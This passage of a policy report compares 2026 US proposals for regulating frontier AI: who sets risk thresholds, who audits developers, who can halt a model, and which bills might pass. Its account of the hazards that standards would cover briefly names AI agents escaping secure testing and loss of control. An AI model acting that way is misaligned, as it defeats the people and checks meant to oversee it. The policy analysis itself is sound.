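A principle can also stay vague indefinitely, because a company that benefits from the vagueness has no reason to ask for a more specific rule. A law could prevent this by setting deadlines for the agency to publish its first specific thresholds and to revise them later. Some parts could become specific sooner than others. For example, an agency could require minimum protection against theft of a model's weights well before it knew how to estimate the chance of an epidemic.

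### The American proposals of 2026

American lawmakers and companies proposed several plans in 2026 that combine these designs. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June, and Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July. Three other House members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November.

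Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar drafted a bill on catastrophic risk, The News International reported. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a separate framework in October. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), published in November, proposes that federal agencies sort AI models by how dangerous they are.

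None of these plans had become law by early December. The table shows how each would divide the work.

| Plan | Who writes the threshold | Who checks | Who can stop a model | What reasons are owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developers, as in the state laws it would copy | The federal testing centre before release, and private auditors | Not the testing centre | Developers publish transparency reports |
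| Anthropic's June framework | Developers, but officials can act on a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | An independent evaluator that the developer engages | An agency, on listed grounds and perhaps only through a court | Developers publish risk reports, and evaluators publish reviews of them |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Congress requires "adequate mitigation", and developers write the plans | Licensed private verifiers | The government | Developers publish information about their models |
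| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Congress requires reasonable steps to prevent harm | The commerce secretary | The government | Developers prove their case if the secretary asks |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Developers, through required safety frameworks | Outside reviewers | The government, in a serious and immediate danger | Developers disclose more about their work |
| Cantwell's framework | A federal standards agency | Government testers, independent experts and auditors | A model waits until an audit confirms that it meets the standards | Developers disclose serious risks and incidents |
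| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Several federal agencies | Federal examiners inside the companies | The plan gives no explicit power | Agencies publish the scale, and defence contractors disclose known risks |

#### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint would turn the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and stop states from making their own. Those laws let each developer set its own risk threshold. The blueprint would also require the federal testing centre to evaluate a model before the developer releases it.

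The centre could not block a release based on its evaluation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that examined the blueprint clause by clause. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the result. The requirement would therefore matter more if the centre had more staff. A House draft from June would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present funding, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

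The blueprint also relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. The centre would develop the missing measurements later, together with the companies it measures. The Institute for Security and Technology worries most that the state rules would be gone before the federal ones work, because Congress can cancel state laws in a day, while reliable tests and qualified auditors may take years.

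The think tank also questions the plan to build a market of private assessors from scratch, because there are only about five frontier developers to assess and a government team might be faster and more independent. This is a good objection to regulatory markets generally, since a private regulator with one or two possible clients can hardly afford to lose one.

#### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic proposes stronger enforcement. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict one already in use. It could act on four grounds:

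- The developer has not published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

One of the framework's optional limits on government power would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would make political abuse harder, because an official who disliked a company could not act against it without one of the listed violations. But it would also let the evaluator decide what "significant" means. If two evaluators each estimated a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of disaster and only one called it significant, the agency could act only in that case.

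The choice of evaluator would therefore matter a lot. Anthropic recognises that companies may look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. A government agency could eventually take over the evaluator's job. Congress could also make the choice of evaluator matter less by specifying how likely a disaster has to be before the risk counts as significant.

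The framework would set stricter requirements for developers' explanations than for their thresholds. Developers' safety frameworks would not have to include a threshold, although California's law already requires developers to describe how they set thresholds. But each developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, with enough evidence for readers to reach a conclusion similar to that of someone with full access. This standard would be demanding, given how much evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's investigation of its research.

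Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that lawmakers could begin with a lighter approach and strengthen it as models improve and evaluators gain experience. By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted stricter rules. His outline for legislation included safety thresholds that companies must meet before they develop their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. It also included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build its successor. A government can make thresholds compulsory without writing them, however, as California does by enforcing thresholds that companies choose for themselves.

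#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the closest of these plans to Hadfield and Clark's. According to Fathom (2026), it sets one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and licenses competing private organisations to check that developers meet it. The government can revoke an organisation's licence if its work is inadequate. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the duties vary with the size of the developer.

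"Adequate" is as vague as the words in the companies' own frameworks, so in practice the verifiers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and they would compete for the business of the companies they judge. Fathom supports the bill, but it hoped to become a certifier under California's SB 813 and may have a similar interest here. It wants the bill changed so that the government can make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, instead of acting only when a catastrophe is imminent.

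OpenAI also backs the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, who runs an AI governance programme at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour unless other measures support them. If a verifier finds inadequate safeguards, someone needs the power to order better ones.

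#### The Senate draft

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft Senate bill relies on a principle, a "duty of care". Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September senators were considering such a duty, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) adds that the government could block models and that the bill would override state AI laws.

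This would bring back something like the ban that New York dropped, with a federal department applying it instead of a state's Attorney General. It would be just as vague, but the commerce secretary could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance and explaining each decision. The order against Fable 5, which came from the same department, is a reason for the law to require the secretary to do both.

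#### Government standards and a hazard scale

Cantwell would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the federal testing centre, write the standards. According to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), these would be clear, measurable and based on risk, and a developer should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets them. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* lists the dangers the standards would cover, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and agents that escape from secure testing.

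Cantwell's plan comes closest to the request in the September letter to Senate leaders (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Her standards could include an official maximum level of risk, or they could specify safeguards without limiting how much risk may remain.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a set of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for putting them into practice.

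An AI hazard scale would follow the example of the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets for laboratories. A laboratory that works with the Ebola virus needs the highest biosafety level, which requires sealed suits or cabinets and tightly controlled air. The virus determines the level, which in turn determines the precautions. On the AI scale, a model's abilities would determine the level.

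A hazard level is therefore closer to a capability threshold than to a risk threshold. It specifies which precautions something dangerous needs, but not what likelihood of disaster is acceptable once they are in place. Whoever chooses the precautions still makes that judgement, and a published scale should include the reasons for it. Otherwise the public would know that a model was at level 3, but not how much danger the government thought would remain with level 3 safeguards in place.

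Six months may be enough for a first version because the agencies would not have to agree on a probability, though it is short compared with the seven years between Three Mile Island and the final nuclear safety goals. Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High level already describe roughly the same danger, so officials could use them as a draft. But officials would have to replace words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" with criteria that evaluators can test, or the official scale would be as hard to apply as the companies' versions.

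AI models would also be harder to classify than nuclear facilities. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. A model's abilities are harder to measure, and they can grow when someone gives the model better tools, so the agencies would need a rule for reclassifying models after release. Real incidents would help them test the levels for cyberattacks and loss of control, but there has been no AI-assisted epidemic to test the biological levels against.

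The proposal would put federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models. They could examine only national security matters, and would have no say over a chatbot's opinions or a company's business decisions. This would partly address the Cato Institute's concern about political abuse. Unlike METR's team at Anthropic, examiners with a legal right of access would not depend on the company's continued agreement.

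The examiners would have no explicit power to halt a model. The plan's specific penalties fall mainly on defence contractors that conceal or recklessly ignore serious risks. If an examiner found level 2 safeguards on a level 3 model made for the general public, the law would still have to specify who could order the developer to strengthen them.

### What could pass

The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027, when the new Congress begins, unless both chambers pass it first. According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September that a combined bill would get a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has instead been rewriting the act and may go ahead without him. The new version would require audits and disclosure when a company uses AI to build better AI.

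The Senate draft has also slowed. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week. They left for the election without advancing a comprehensive AI package, and in November Cruz was hoping for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Cantwell could then chair the Commerce Committee, which would improve the chances of her plan for government standards.

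Democrats will still need Republican votes. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The Associated Press notes that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. Democrats have at least 259 House seats, so they could need as many as 31 Republicans there and 11 in the Senate.

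Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Instead of deciding how much risk from such systems is tolerable, Congress would set a capability threshold itself, and no safeguard could make a model above it acceptable. Congress would still need a test for whether a model is superintelligent, and a different threshold for the less capable models that companies already sell.

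The plans also disagree about whether states may set stricter rules. OpenAI's blueprint and the Senate draft would override state laws, while Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only weaker ones. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) likewise describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Under a federal floor, California could add a maximum probability of harm even if Congress started with a vague standard. If Congress overrode state laws on developers' thresholds, a vague federal standard could let companies decide how much risk is acceptable nationwide.
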